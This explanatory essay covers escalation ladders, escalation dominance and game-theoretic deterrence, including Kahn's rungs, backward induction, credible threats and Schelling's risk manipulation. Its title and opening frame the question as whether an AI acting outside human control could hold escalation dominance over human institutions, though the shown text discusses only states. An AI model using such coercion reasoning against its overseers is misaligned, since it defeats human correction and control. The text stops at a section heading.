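# Escalation dominance: when a weaker party's threats fail, and whether an AI could hold it over human institutions

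## What are an escalation ladder and escalation dominance?

An escalation ladder is a list of the actions open to the sides in a conflict, ordered from the mildest to the most severe. Each level is called a rung. One side has escalation dominance when it can make every further step up the ladder a losing choice for the other side, and the other side cannot do the same in return. The American strategist Herman Kahn introduced the term escalation dominance in the 1960s while thinking about a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The idea applies to any contest in which two sides can keep answering each other with stronger measures, whether they are states, a company and a union, or human institutions and an AI system that acts outside their control.

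### Deterrence, credibility and graduated response

Kahn was working on a problem in deterrence, which means preventing an act by making someone expect a response that would make it not worth doing. A shop can deter thieves in two ways. It threatens punishment when it puts up a sign promising to prosecute shoplifters. It threatens denial when it locks the razor blades in a cabinet, so that a thief who tries will probably leave with nothing. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force by the American research organisation RAND, argues that threats of punishment deter more reliably when backed by visible means of denial. An opponent with a great deal at stake will put up with a lot of punishment. If it also thinks the threatener has little at stake, it will doubt that the punishment is coming at all.

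That doubt concerns the threat's credibility, or how far the target believes that the threatener would carry it out. A parent could cancel the family holiday over an unwashed plate, but a child who knows that the parent wants the holiday too has reason to doubt the threat. The United States faced the same problem after January 1954, when Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced a policy of "massive retaliation", which implied that it would answer any Soviet attack with nuclear weapons. Forrest Morgan (2012), in *Dancing with the Bear*, recounts that critics asked almost at once whether Moscow would believe the threat. The Soviet Union could retaliate with its own nuclear weapons, so a threat to start a nuclear war over a minor provocation was hard to take seriously.

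Credibility also depends on more than the size of the weapon. In a collection of his writings from the Hudson Institute, which he founded, Kahn says that early in the nuclear age Britain could probably have done more damage to the Soviet Union than the Soviet Union could have done to the United States. Yet Americans worried a great deal about the Soviets, while Kahn was fairly sure that Soviet leaders did not worry much about Britain.

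Graduated response is a policy of answering misconduct with steps of rising severity. A library sends a reminder, then charges a fine, then blocks the card. Borrowers believe the library will send the reminder and charge the fine, but they wouldn't believe a threat to go straight to court over one late paperback. The Kennedy administration reasoned similarly when it replaced massive retaliation with "flexible response". *Reconstructing the Ladder*, by Lo, Ng and Lo, describes how the administration built up conventional forces so that it could meet a small Soviet incursion with a response short of nuclear war.

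### Kahn's 44 rungs

Kahn set out the best-known ladder in *On Escalation* (1965). It has 44 rungs in seven groups, and the character of the conflict changes sharply at the threshold between one group and the next. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Managing Crises in the Information Age* (2022) lists all the rungs, and Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* reproduces much of what Kahn wrote about each.

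The bottom three rungs are diplomatic gestures and declarations. The traditional crises, rungs 4 to 9, lie above the threshold that Kahn named "don't rock the boat". They include the show of force at rung 5, in which a government hints through its actions that violence is possible. In the intense crises, rungs 10 to 20, people start to believe that a nuclear war could really happen. These rungs include large conventional war at rung 12, in which neither side uses its nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and "barely nuclear war" at rung 15, in which a nuclear bomb goes off by accident or one side pretends that the explosion was an accident.

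Deliberate nuclear use begins at rung 21, and Kahn expected the first bombs to be used more to warn and bargain than to destroy. At rung 26 one side attacks the other's homeland for the first time, perhaps with a single explosion over an empty desert. From rung 32 the two sides fight a general war but try to spare each other's cities, and from rung 39 they attack the cities too. At rung 44, "spasm or insensate war", they fire everything and nobody is in control.

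Kahn treated the ladder as "a methodological device", a list of options for thinking with, and no crisis had to follow any particular path up it. Kahn wrote that an elevator in a seven-floor department store, with a choice of goods on each floor, would have served as well. *On Escalation* has a chapter on the metaphor's defects, which Morgan summarises. The rungs are unevenly spaced and unequally important. Soviet leaders would probably not picture the same ladder as American ones. The metaphor may also overstate both sides' ability to think clearly and communicate, particularly near the top. According to Krepon (2009), American nuclear plans nevertheless relied on Soviet forces respecting the rungs, an assumption found after the Cold War to be badly mistaken. A 1965 review of the book in the New York Review of Books quotes Kahn's warning to governments that "slow, rung-by-rung escalation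 in international crises is a dangerous strategy".

RAND added the objection that people climb ladders on purpose, whereas states often escalate by accident or without noticing. It preferred the image of climbers crossing a treacherous ravine face, where a fall leads to the worst outcome at the bottom. It also defined escalation in a way that covers these cases, as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Such thresholds exist only in people's minds, so the two sides can disagree about whether anyone has crossed one. In 1995, for example, NATO planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target in western Bosnia because the missiles suited the job, but Serbian leaders saw their use as a major escalation.

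### Up and sideways

The image of a ladder captures only vertical escalation, which raises the intensity of a conflict through heavier weapons or more sensitive targets. Conflicts can also escalate horizontally, by spreading to new places, targets or kinds of pressure. If two neighbours are quarrelling over noise, turning the music up is vertical escalation, and writing to the other's landlord is horizontal escalation.

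Kahn had allowed for this with three ways to escalate: increasing intensity, widening the area, and "compounding". RAND took compounding to mean doing the first two together. In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation* (2018), Fischerkeller and Harknett think RAND misread Kahn, and that he meant extending the conflict to allies or clients. Writers on strategy have since broadened sideways escalation to include moves in whole other domains, such as trade and climate policy. Some sideways moves aren't worth making. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration floated the idea of responding to a Soviet attack on Western Europe by attacking Cuba or targets in the Far East, where American conventional forces were stronger. The idea failed when people realised that Moscow might gladly give up its interests there in exchange for a victory in Europe.

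Sideways escalation makes escalation dominance harder to judge. A side that expects to win on every higher rung may still be wrong about its advantage, because its opponent could widen the conflict instead of intensifying it.

### Three definitions of dominance

Writers use "escalation dominance" for at least three conditions. Kahn's is the least demanding. RAND's depends on which side can hurt the other by escalating. The term later became shorthand for superiority on every rung of the ladder, and Miles (2018) defends a version of this in *Escalation Dominance in America's Oldest New Nuclear Strategy*.

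| Definition | What the dominant side must have | How much of the ladder it must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn, *On Escalation* (1965) | "Marked advantages", other things being equal | A given region |
| RAND, *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) | A way to escalate that costs the opponent, who has no escalation that would improve its own position | The moves still open to either side |
| Later shorthand, as in Miles | Superiority, meaning the ability to prevail | Every rung |

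Kahn's wording allows a side to dominate one part of the ladder and be hopeless on another. In a book published in 1984, after his death, Kahn set a much stricter standard, under which escalation dominance required that Soviet leaders always prefer conciliation to further conflict. He warned that this called for far larger forces than were needed to destroy the Soviet Union in reply to an attack. Miles, who worked on deterrence policy under Presidents Obama and Trump, gives a good reason not to call partial superiority escalation dominance. A side that wins on high rungs and loses on low ones will feel pressure to climb, so a partial advantage can cause the escalation that dominance is supposed to prevent.

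For RAND, the ideal was to be able to win at any level and to choose the level. It offered escalation dominance as a more plausible goal. The shorthand definition of escalation dominance therefore describes RAND's ideal rather than what RAND meant by the term.

The definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same conflict. Suppose a large country and a small one are in a dispute, and the ladder between them has three rungs: trade sanctions, a naval blockade and air strikes. The small country supplies a metal that the large one badly needs, so it has the advantage on sanctions. The large country would win easily on the other two rungs, with little harm to itself. It has dominance in the upper region under Kahn's wording. It also has dominance under RAND's, since it can move up to a blockade that hurts the small country, and no move up would help the small country. It does not have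 dominance under the shorthand, because it loses on the bottom rung.

Suppose the large country would win on all three rungs, but the small one could, before losing an air war, sink ships worth more to the large country than everything in dispute. The large country has escalation dominance by the shorthand but not by RAND's definition, because the small country can escalate in a way that does its opponent serious harm, and might well get what it wants by doing so. A threat works through the harm it would do, which can be great even if the side making it would lose. RAND's definition is therefore the better one to reason with, provided it covers every further rung and not just the next.

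Miles also warns against using "dominance" loosely to mean that a side can match whatever the other does, which describes flexible response. The ability to match an opponent makes it doubt that it would win, but a side has dominance only if its opponent is sure of losing.

### Able to win, ready to climb

All three definitions are mainly about capability, meaning what would happen if the two sides reached a given rung. People also use "escalation dominance" to mean that one side is more willing than the other to go there. This mix of meanings goes back to Kahn, who called escalation a "competition in risk-taking". Fischerkeller and Harknett note that Kahn described two classes of strategy for a limited conflict. A side can exploit the features of the rung it is on, as an army with better tanks does in a tank battle, or it can exploit both sides' fear of the higher rungs.

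Later writers often combine the ability to escalate with the willingness to do so. Derasat's *Why escalation dominance is not formal game theory but is still useful*, an essay on the conflict in Iran, calls a side dominant if it is better placed to "endure, control, or benefit from" successive stages of escalation. Endurance depends partly on stockpiles and partly on what a population will tolerate. *Is escalation inevitable*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, gives the advantage to actors "willing or able to escalate", implying that either is enough.

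Neither is usually enough on its own. Kahn observed in 1965 that in almost every colonial conflict since the Second World War, the colonial power had the physical strength to hold the uprising down indefinitely. When a reporter asked him that year why the United States did not use its enormous power in Vietnam, he answered "public opinion", according to The New York Review of Books. In the autumn of 2022, Georgetown Security Studies Review similarly described Russia as having a near monopoly on escalation against Ukraine but being held back by its appetite for risk, given how other countries might respond.

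Willingness to escalate is also not enough without capability. A party that is eager to escalate but loses at every level only suffers a worse defeat sooner, unless its opponent fears the damage along the way more than it fears giving in.

Capability and willingness are hard to separate completely, because how bad an outcome is for one side depends on how much that side minds it. RAND noted that American reluctance to kill civilians often gives insurgents an advantage. That advantage doesn't come from a shortage of American firepower. Still, capability and willingness are worth assessing separately, because a bigger arsenal changes what a side could do on a rung but may not change what it is willing to do.

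### Stronger overall is not yet dominant

A state with a large military budget and arsenal can still be strong on one rung of the escalation ladder and weak on another. The lower rungs rely on diplomats, banks and intelligence services, and the higher ones on armies and missile crews. Lo and colleagues give the example of a country that could fight a nuclear war well but a border skirmish badly. One side's strength on a rung can also lead its opponent to move to a different one. Miles argues that if Russia believed it would lose a conventional war with the United States, it would have a reason to move up to limited nuclear use, where it competes better.

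The weaker side can also add rungs. India developed plans for quick, limited strikes into Pakistan in response to militant attacks, hoping to stay below the point at which Pakistan would use nuclear weapons. Pakistan then tested a short-range nuclear missile in 2011. Lo and colleagues report that many observers saw the missile as an attempt to put a nuclear rung lower on the ladder, at the level where India had hoped to operate. Parties with far fewer resources can do something similar by turning to irregular warfare or using their own citizens as human shields. RAND concluded that true dominance is rarely attainable in any challenging confrontation.

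Even real dominance coerces an opponent only to the extent that the opponent knows about it, so a secret weapon that may win a war doesn't deter anyone beforehand. An opponent that knows it would lose may still fight if it can do damage until the end. Miles describes this as a gamble that the stronger side will concede rather than endure the losses that winning would involve.

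## Why do a weaker party's threats fail when the stronger party wins at every rung?

A weaker party's threat fails when both sides know that the stronger party would rather take the harm than give up what it wants. On an escalation ladder, this is hard to judge one rung at a time, because the value of standing firm now depends on what would happen next. Game theorists therefore use backward induction. They start with the last possible decision and work out which option is better for the side making it. They then use that result to work out the decision before it, and repeat this until they reach the first decision.

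### A contest in three rounds

Suppose two parties want the same prize, which is worth 10 to each of them, and the contest lasts at most three rounds. In each round, the weaker party either yields, which gives the stronger party the prize, or presses. If it presses, the stronger party either withdraws, which gives the weaker party the prize, or persists. Each time the stronger party persists, it loses 1 and the weaker party loses 4. The contest then moves to the next round or, after round three, ends with the stronger party taking the prize.

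We start in round three. If the weaker party presses, the stronger party gets 0 by withdrawing and 10 − 1 = 9 by persisting, so it persists. The weaker party can work this out, so it yields and gets 0 rather than pressing and getting −4.

In round two, the stronger party knows that the weaker will yield in round three. If it persists, it loses 1 now and gains 10 a round later, so it again nets 9, against 0 for yielding. The weaker party again gets −4 if it persists and 0 if it yields, so it yields. The same reasoning applies in round one, so the weaker party yields at once and neither side loses anything. Its threat to press in round one is empty even though pressing would do harm, because the stronger party would accept a loss of 1 to win a prize worth 10.

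In the next example, the stronger party loses 12 in round three instead of 1, and everything else stays the same. The table shows what it gets by persisting in each round, counting only the losses and gains still to come. Withdrawing always gives it 0.

| Round | Persisting, if round three costs 1 | Persisting, if round three costs 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Two | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
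| One | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The stronger party would now withdraw in round three, because persisting would mean suffering 12 in harm for a prize worth 10. It therefore has no reason to persist in round two, where it would suffer 1 only to reach a round it would abandon. The same reasoning applies to round one. So the stronger party withdraws the first time the weaker one presses, even though rounds one and two would harm it no more than before, and the weaker party takes the prize without doing any harm.

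One undominated rung therefore restores deterrence on every rung below it, but not on the rungs above. Suppose the stronger party would lose 12 by fighting in round two but only 1 by fighting in round three. It would withdraw in rounds one and two, but would win a contest that somehow began in round three. So a stronger party that can skip the damaging rung, perhaps by destroying the weaker party's weapons before the weaker party can use them, doesn't need to fear it. Adding a fourth round with a small loss wouldn't help the stronger party, because it would still lose 12 in round two before getting there.

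### The general condition

Let V be the value of the prize to the stronger party and c its cost of persisting on a given rung. In such contests, the stronger party has escalation dominance if c is less than V on every rung and pressing costs the weaker party something on every rung. If c is greater than V on any rung, the weaker party wins on that rung and all the rungs below it.

The stronger party decides whether to keep fighting by weighing the prize against what it would lose on the next rung alone. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and the stronger party would lose 6 in each of three rounds. It would lose 18 by fighting all three, more than the prize is worth, but it still persists in every round because it expects the weaker party to yield immediately afterwards, and losing 6 to win 10 is worthwhile. If the losses on each rung are smaller than the prize, the weaker party can't deter the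 stronger one by raising the total losses across the ladder, unless the stronger party believes it will have to climb several rungs.

It also makes no difference which side suffers more, because each side compares only its own options. The weaker party could lose 0.4 or 400 instead of 4, and it would still yield in the original contest. In *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, Slantchev (2014) rejects the common claim that a credible threat has to hurt its target more than it hurts the threatener. In the notes' stylised version of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States would lose 10 in a war and the Soviet Union 5. If the Soviets run an American blockade, the United States loses 10 by fighting or 15 by backing down, so it fights. The Soviets would lose 5 in that war and only 2 by respecting the blockade, so they respect it.

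This means weaker parties can deter with a threat even if carrying it out would hurt them badly, and a superpower can't rely on being the side that loses less.

The condition depends on both capability and willingness. In the version where round three costs 12, the stronger party could regain dominance by building defences that cut the cost to 9, or by coming to want the prize more, so that V rises from 10 to 13. The two changes have the same effect in the model, but an outsider can count missile interceptors and has to guess how much a government wants an island.

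Backward induction also needs a last round to start from. If the same contest could go on forever, with the stronger party losing 1 each round and the weaker party losing 4, two opposite outcomes would both make sense. The weaker party might always yield because it expects the stronger always to persist. Or the stronger party might always withdraw because it expects the weaker always to press, in which case it would lose 1 by persisting for another round and gain nothing. The stronger party therefore needs some way to finish the contest as well as smaller losses in each round.

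### Threats that the weaker party would not carry out

In the three-round contest, the harm follows automatically when the weaker party presses and the stronger persists. With most real threats, the threatener must still decide whether to carry them out. Suppose that in round three the weaker party must choose whether to set off harm that would lower its opponent's payoff by 12 and its own by 4. It has already lost the prize by then, so it gets −4 by carrying out the threat and 0 by dropping it, and it drops it. The stronger party expects this and persists, so the weaker party goes back to yielding in round one, even though it could still do the harm.

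The threat would work if giving in were worse than fighting. If surrender would leave the weaker party at −6, perhaps because an occupation would follow, then a fight that leaves it at −4 is the better choice. Otherwise the weaker party can try to give up its choice, either by handing the decision to someone more willing to act or by making retreat impossible, which Slantchev calls burning bridges. In Slantchev's example, two sides each decide whether to escalate. They lose 5 each if both do, and if only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. When neither can commit itself beforehand, each may escalate with a probability of 20 per cent, which gives each an average payoff of −0.2. A side that visibly destroys its own ability to back down gets 1, because the other side then does better to back down and lose 1 than to escalate and lose 5.

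Small encroachments make a weaker party's threat even less credible. If its opponent takes the prize in ten parts worth 1 each, the weaker party must decide each time whether to accept a loss of 4 to punish a loss of 1. Slantchev describes how the Soviet Union might have taken West Berlin this way, first sending advisers to East Germany, then tank brigades, then a division to calm border incidents it had arranged itself. No single step would have looked like the invasion the United States had promised to resist.

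### Capable threats and credible threats

The political scientist Frank Zagare and the mathematician Marc Kilgour built a theory of deterrence around which threats a rational party would carry out. Their paper *Asymmetric Deterrence* (1993) models a challenger that wants to change the status quo and a defender that wants to keep it. The challenger can leave things alone or start a crisis. If it starts one, the defender can give in or resist, and if the defender resists, the challenger must back down or fight. Each side knows whether it would rather fight than back down, but isn't sure about the other.

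*Perfect Deterrence Theory*, a later overview by Zagare, analyzes a game with the same moves in which both sides know everything. In this theory, a threat is capable if the threatened side prefers the status quo to the conflict that would follow, and credible if the threatener prefers that conflict to giving in. A large arsenal therefore makes a threat capable only if the target would rather do without what it wants than suffer the consequences.

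Threats can have either property without the other. In 1914 Germany would have invaded Belgium whether or not Belgium resisted, so the Belgian threat to resist was not capable. Kilgour and Zagare (2007), in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, add that it wasn't credible either, because Germany didn't expect Belgium to fight. They suggest that the British threat to defend Belgium may have been capable, but the German chancellor didn't believe it. Kim (2020), in *Implications of Perfect Deterrence Theory for South Korea*, has an example of the reverse. In 1597 the Korean admiral Yi Sun-sin faced at least 133 Japanese warships with 13 of his own and plainly meant to fight to the death. His threat was as credible as a threat can be, but 13 ships didn't look capable of much, and the Japanese attacked. (Yi won.)

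Zagare solves three versions of the game by backward induction:

| Defender's threat to resist | Challenger's threat to fight on | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Credible but not capable | Credible | The challenger makes its demand and the two sides fight |
| Capable but not credible | Not credible | The challenger leaves the status quo alone |
| Capable but not credible | Credible | The challenger makes its demand and the defender gives in |

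Deterrence succeeds in the middle row even though the defender would rather give in than fight. The challenger would also rather back down than fight, so it will back down if the defender resists. The defender can therefore resist safely, and the challenger does better not to start. Zagare concludes that a capable threat is necessary but not sufficient for deterrence, and that a credible threat is neither necessary nor sufficient. The outcome sometimes depends on the challenger's resolve, which strategists can miss if they study only the defender's.

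### The game with two levels

An escalation ladder needs at least two levels of conflict. *Assessing Competing Defense Postures* (Zagare and Kilgour, 1995) uses a two-stage game to connect the credibility of threats at each stage with the stability of deterrence. The challenger again moves first, but the defender can now concede, respond in kind or escalate. If the defender responds in kind, the challenger can settle for a limited conflict or escalate, and if the challenger escalates, the defender must escalate too or lose. If the defender escalates first, the challenger must escalate too or lose.

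Kilgour and Zagare's 2007 article assigns numbers to the outcomes. The challenger gets 100 if the defender concedes at once, 60 from the status quo, 45 if it wins by escalating, 40 from a limited conflict, 25 from all-out conflict and 20 if it backs down after the defender escalates. A defender that gets 60 from a limited conflict and 50 from conceding is willing to fight at the lower level. If the same defender gets 20 from losing at the upper level and 0 from all-out conflict, it would rather lose than fight at that level.

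If the defender responds in kind, the challenger will escalate, because the defender will then give way and the challenger will get 45 instead of 40. That leaves the defender with 20. If the defender escalates first, it ends up with 0, because this challenger would rather fight than back down. Conceding immediately gives the defender 50, so it concedes. The challenger can foresee this, so it starts the crisis.

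Now suppose all-out conflict is worth 30 to the defender instead of 0. The defender would then fight at the top level, so escalating would bring the challenger 25 instead of 45, and the challenger would rather stay in the limited conflict for 40. The defender therefore gains by responding in kind, which brings it 60 instead of 50. Because the challenger prefers the status quo at 60 to a limited conflict at 40, it doesn't challenge. The payoffs at the lower level haven't changed, but the defender's threat there now works because of what the defender would do one level up.

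Kilgour and Zagare show that when both sides know each other's preferences, deterrence holds in this game if either the defender has a credible threat at both levels or the challenger would rather back down than fight all-out. In the second case, the defender doesn't need a credible threat at either level, because it can escalate straight to the top level, where the challenger will back down. This challenger is the counterpart of the stronger party that withdraws because it would lose 12 in round three.

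The two-level game also exposes a weakness in the three-round example, which assumes that the stronger party can retreat from any rung without loss. Consider a defender that would fight all-out rather than lose at the top, but would rather concede than fight a limited conflict. The Eisenhower administration's policy of massive retaliation relied on a similar posture. In the two-level game, all-out conflict is worth only 25 to the challenger, while the status quo is worth 60. But if the challenger would still rather fight than back down, the defender concedes, because conceding gives it 50 and all-out conflict gives it 30. If retreating does the stronger party more harm at higher rungs, a rung can be bad enough to make it regret having started but not bad enough to make it stop. So a rung protects the weaker party at lower rungs only if the stronger party would rather retreat from that rung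 than fight there, or if the weaker party is willing to fight on the way up.

Escalation dominance can be made precise if the person using the idea writes down what each side would get on every rung. The economist Omar AlUbaydli, in an essay on Iran for Derasat, treats it as a rule of thumb that has no agreed mathematical form and doesn't appear in academic papers on game theory. The first claim is fair, but *Perfect Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2000) has a section on escalation dominance in the two-level game, with a set of preferences to illustrate it.

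### Costs already paid

In backward induction, each choice depends only on the costs and gains still to come. Suppose the stronger party persists by mistake through rounds one and two of the contest in which round three costs 12. It has spent 2 and must now either withdraw or pay 12 for a prize worth 10. It can't recover the 2 either way, so it should withdraw. The same reasoning can keep a party in a contest it regrets entering. If each round costs 6 and the weaker party unexpectedly presses three times, the stronger party will have spent 12 before the last decision, more than the prize is worth, and should still pay another 6 to win 10.

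People often find it hard to think like this. A government that has lost soldiers may feel that withdrawing would betray them. If withdrawing in round three would feel like a loss of 3, then persisting, at a loss of 2, becomes the better choice, and a rung that should have stopped the stronger party no longer does. This suggests that a damaging rung deters most reliably before escalation begins.

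Sunk costs can still affect what the other side believes. In an article on military threats, Slantchev distinguishes between sinking costs, which a party bears whatever happens, and tying its hands, which leaves it worse off only if it fails to do what it said. An expensive mobilisation that the stronger party can't recover doesn't change the comparison between c and V, but it may reveal that V is high. A public vow never to retreat does change the comparison, because withdrawing is now worth less than 0.

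### When the payoffs are uncertain

So far both sides have known the numbers. Suppose the contest has reached round three and the weaker party can't tell whether its opponent would lose 1 or 12 by persisting. Let q be the probability that the loss is 12. Pressing gains the weaker party 10 if the opponent's loss is 12 and loses it 4 if that loss is 1, so on average it brings 10q − 4(1 − q), which is positive when q is above two sevenths, or about 29 per cent. A weaker party can therefore rationally press even when it will probably lose. If the opponent's loss turns out to be 1, the two sides end up in a fight they would have avoided had both known that number.

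Uncertainty also gives the stronger party a reason to bluff in the early rounds. If only a truly dominant party persisted in round one, the weaker party would take persistence as proof of dominance and yield. A party that would back down in round three could then lose 1 in round one, pass for a dominant party and collect 10. Because the weaker party knows this, it can't fully trust persistence as a sign of dominance, and some escalation becomes likely.

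With full information, Kilgour and Zagare's two-level game never ends in a limited conflict. With uncertainty, a challenger may start a crisis because it expects the defender to give in, and then be surprised when the defender responds in kind. A defender that resists at the lower level may well also fight at the upper one, so the challenger decides not to escalate and the conflict stays limited. Other outcomes, including all-out war, can be just as rational. *Modeling 'Massive Retaliation'*, which studies a defender that can only escalate or give in, also finds that war can be rational when neither side is sure what the other prefers.

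Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, asks how two sides can both be optimistic when one is obviously stronger. Debs starts from wars in which the stronger state had at least three times the weaker one's material capabilities, and in one case 77 times. In each of the model's two periods, the strong state offers a division of some benefit, and the weak state can accept or fight. Each state is unsure of the other's fighting strength and resolve. The strong state makes a harsh offer, hoping its opponent will collapse in the first battle. The weak state refuses, hoping to survive that battle and then find its opponent tired of fighting. Both hopes can be reasonable because they are about different things. Debs applies this argument to the Pacific War of 1941 to 1945.

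Debs also considers whether yielding invites more demands. In the three-round contest, yielding gives the weaker party 0 and no further losses follow. If yielding would instead lead to a further loss of 5 that fighting could prevent, the weaker party should press at a cost of 4, even when it is certain to lose the prize. Other scholars have used the prospect of further demands to explain why powerful states struggle to coerce weak ones. Debs is not persuaded that it explains wars by itself, because a weak state that expects more demands later can ask for better terms now.

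Uncertainty makes these theories harder to test. In Kilgour and Zagare's numerical example, any set of beliefs is consistent with between two and six patterns of rational behaviour by the two sides. Kim accepts that this takes away some of the theory's predictive power, though it can still help to explain a case afterwards. Zagare cites a study of 2,536 settlements of conflicts between states from 1816 to 1992, which found that settlements imposed by one side lasted longer than negotiated ones. The theory predicts this if an imposed settlement leaves only one side needing to be deterred. Zagare also cites a direct test by the political scientist Stephen Quackenbush, which found the theory's predictions "generally supported by the empirical record". These results fit the theory well, but they test its broad claims about threats and peace more than the specific claim that one damaging rung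 deters challenges at the rungs below it.

### A top rung that ruins both sides

Suppose, finally, that each side would lose 100 in round three. If the harm is automatic, the stronger party withdraws, as it did when the loss was 12, so the extra 88 makes no difference. If the weaker party has to choose whether to set off the harm, the larger loss weakens its position. It might have accepted a loss of 4 to avoid surrender, but few parties would accept a loss of 100 for a prize worth 10. The stronger party expects it to back down, and so persists.

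Zagare describes the same pattern with two thresholds. A threat doesn't deter if the conflict would do less than a minimum amount of harm, and above a maximum, more harm doesn't make deterrence more likely to succeed. Zagare therefore favours a small deterrent over a huge arsenal, because the threat has to be terrible enough to deter but not so terrible that nobody believes it. Massive retaliation was above the upper threshold, and Slantchev notes that many people doubted it even when the United States could strike first.

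Earlier theorists often modelled nuclear crises as the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A crash is the worst result for both, so each driver's threat to keep going is capable but not credible. Zagare points out that the game makes peace hard to explain. If each driver expects the other to swerve, neither has a reason to swerve, and if both are too sensible to crash, it isn't clear why either should fear the other.

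Whether such threats work depends heavily on who has to make the last choice. In Slantchev's version of the Cuban crisis, an American air strike would have left the Soviet Union to choose between fighting, with a loss of 5, and a humiliation, with a loss of 15, so it would have fought. The war at the top rung was equally bad under the blockade, but the blockade let the Soviets stop and lose only 2. A weaker party that can't arrange the choices in its favor, and wouldn't deliberately set off a disaster, can still threaten to make one more likely.

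## Can a weaker party deter by creating a risk of disaster for both sides?

A weaker party can sometimes deter a stronger one by making a disaster more likely, even if it would never choose the disaster. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained this with two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe it. If the first person starts rocking the boat, the other may well pick up the oars. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

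A party can credibly threaten to create a risk of disaster even when the disaster would be so ruinous that nobody would believe a threat to cause it deliberately. A 5 per cent chance of losing 100 is an average loss of 5, which a party might well accept for a prize worth 10.

Schelling imagined a box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, with a small, known probability of starting a total war. The owner sets it going, shows the enemy how it works, and can't stop it until the enemy meets the owner's demands. The daily probability has to be low because the enemy needs time to comply, and the box might start the war before then. In another of Schelling's examples, a driver tries to make an armed hitchhiker give up his weapon by speeding. If the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would have no way to threaten the hitchhiker.

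A threat that creates only a risk of war also remains credible after an opponent ignores it. A government that promises certain retaliation and then does nothing has shown that it was bluffing. But an enemy that runs a one-in-twenty risk of war and avoids war has learned very little, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe. This makes such threats useful against an opponent that advances in small steps. Schelling pictured Western troops in Europe as a series of trip wires, each connected to a chance of general war. The chance would rise as the enemy moved from one wire to the next, so no Western leader would have to decide which step was worth a war.

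### Where the chance comes from

Schelling thought that a crisis works a bit like a roulette box. Radar operators report attacks that aren't happening, officers use authority that their leaders delegated to them, and a hurried decision may depend on who happens to be in the room. Schelling compared the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery towards the bottom. Someone who walks onto it may fall despite trying hard not to, and will drag down anyone roped to them.

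To raise the risk, a leader has to take actions that leave everyone less sure of keeping control, such as sending more troops, bringing in new weapons or joining forces with a headstrong ally. Just announcing that the risk was 2 per cent yesterday and is 7 per cent today won't raise it. Schelling's examples include sending an armoured column towards Berlin if the Soviet Union closed the roads. The column might achieve little by fighting, but Soviet leaders would have to wonder whether either side could stop what came next.

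The chance of disaster must come from something outside the threatener's control. If a government says it "may" retaliate but keeps the decision entirely to itself, it gives the enemy reason to guess that it will choose not to.

The theory is weakest in its reliance on chance, because somebody usually has to order a nuclear launch. Pauly and McDermott, who study the psychology of brinkmanship, stress that using nuclear weapons is a conscious choice. They argue that chance can still play a part because emotions can lead leaders to act in ways that a calculation of gains and losses wouldn't predict.

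Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, notes that Schelling offered no systematic evidence that events could get out of hand in this way. Later research on accidents and on the command of nuclear forces supplied much of that evidence. Powell also cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's finding that, during the Cuban missile crisis, leading officials believed a nuclear war could start without either side making a cold-blooded decision to start one. They accepted some risk of this and deliberately used it to put pressure on the Soviet Union. These findings are good evidence that such a risk can influence governments, although they don't establish how large the risk was.

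### How much risk will each side accept?

Suppose a party can give way and get 0, or stand firm. If it stands firm, there is a probability p of a disaster in which it loses R. Otherwise the other side gives way and it wins a stake worth V. On average, standing firm brings

(1 − p)V − pR.

This is greater than 0 when p is less than V/(V + R). That fraction is the party's critical risk, the highest probability of disaster it will accept rather than give way.

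The idea comes from Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the text of a lecture given in March 1959, described a game in which a victim resists or complies and a threatener then punishes or accepts the result. The threat works if the victim thinks punishment is likely enough to make complying the better choice, even if it isn't certain. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Ellsberg used similar reasoning to consider how likely an American attack would have to seem before Soviet leaders preferred to launch a nuclear first strike.

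If the stake is worth 10 to each side and each would lose 100 in a disaster, both have a critical risk of 10/110, or about 9 per cent. The table shows how the stronger side's critical risk changes if it is better protected or cares less about the stake. The last column assumes that the risk of disaster is 1 per cent a week and that the stronger side knows when its opponent will yield.

| The stronger side's position | V | R | Critical risk | Longest wait it would accept |
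|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the weaker side's | 10 | 100 | 9% | 9 weeks |
| Better protected from the disaster | 10 | 20 | 33% | 40 weeks |
| Less interested in the stake | 1 | 100 | 1% | Less than a week |

In the first row, neither side will accept a higher risk of disaster than the other. In the second, the weaker side gives way first, when the risk passes 9 per cent, because the stronger side would accept up to 33 per cent. In the third, the stronger side gives way at about 1 per cent, even if it would win every battle as the conflict escalated.

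A party's critical risk depends only on the ratio of R to V. A small country and a superpower have the same critical risk if the superpower would lose ten times as much in a disaster but also has ten times as much at stake.

If giving way would itself do a party harm S, perhaps through humiliation, the critical risk becomes (V + S)/(V + R). With S at 5 and the other numbers as in the first row, that is 15/110, about 14 per cent. A weaker party that wants its opponent to back down therefore has good reason to make backing down painless.

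Powell defines a state's resolve as much the same quantity, the maximum risk of a nuclear strike that it will run to prevail. If both sides know which of them is more resolute, there is no crisis, because the less resolute side yields at the outset, as the weaker party did in the three-round contest. So a weaker party that everyone knows to be more resolute may never need to create a risk of disaster. Crises happen when each side thinks it is probably the more resolute.

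Some critics take leaders' caution in real crises as evidence against this theory. Powell thinks they misunderstand it, because leaders can hate running risks but hate backing down even more.

### Why winning each rung came to seem unimportant

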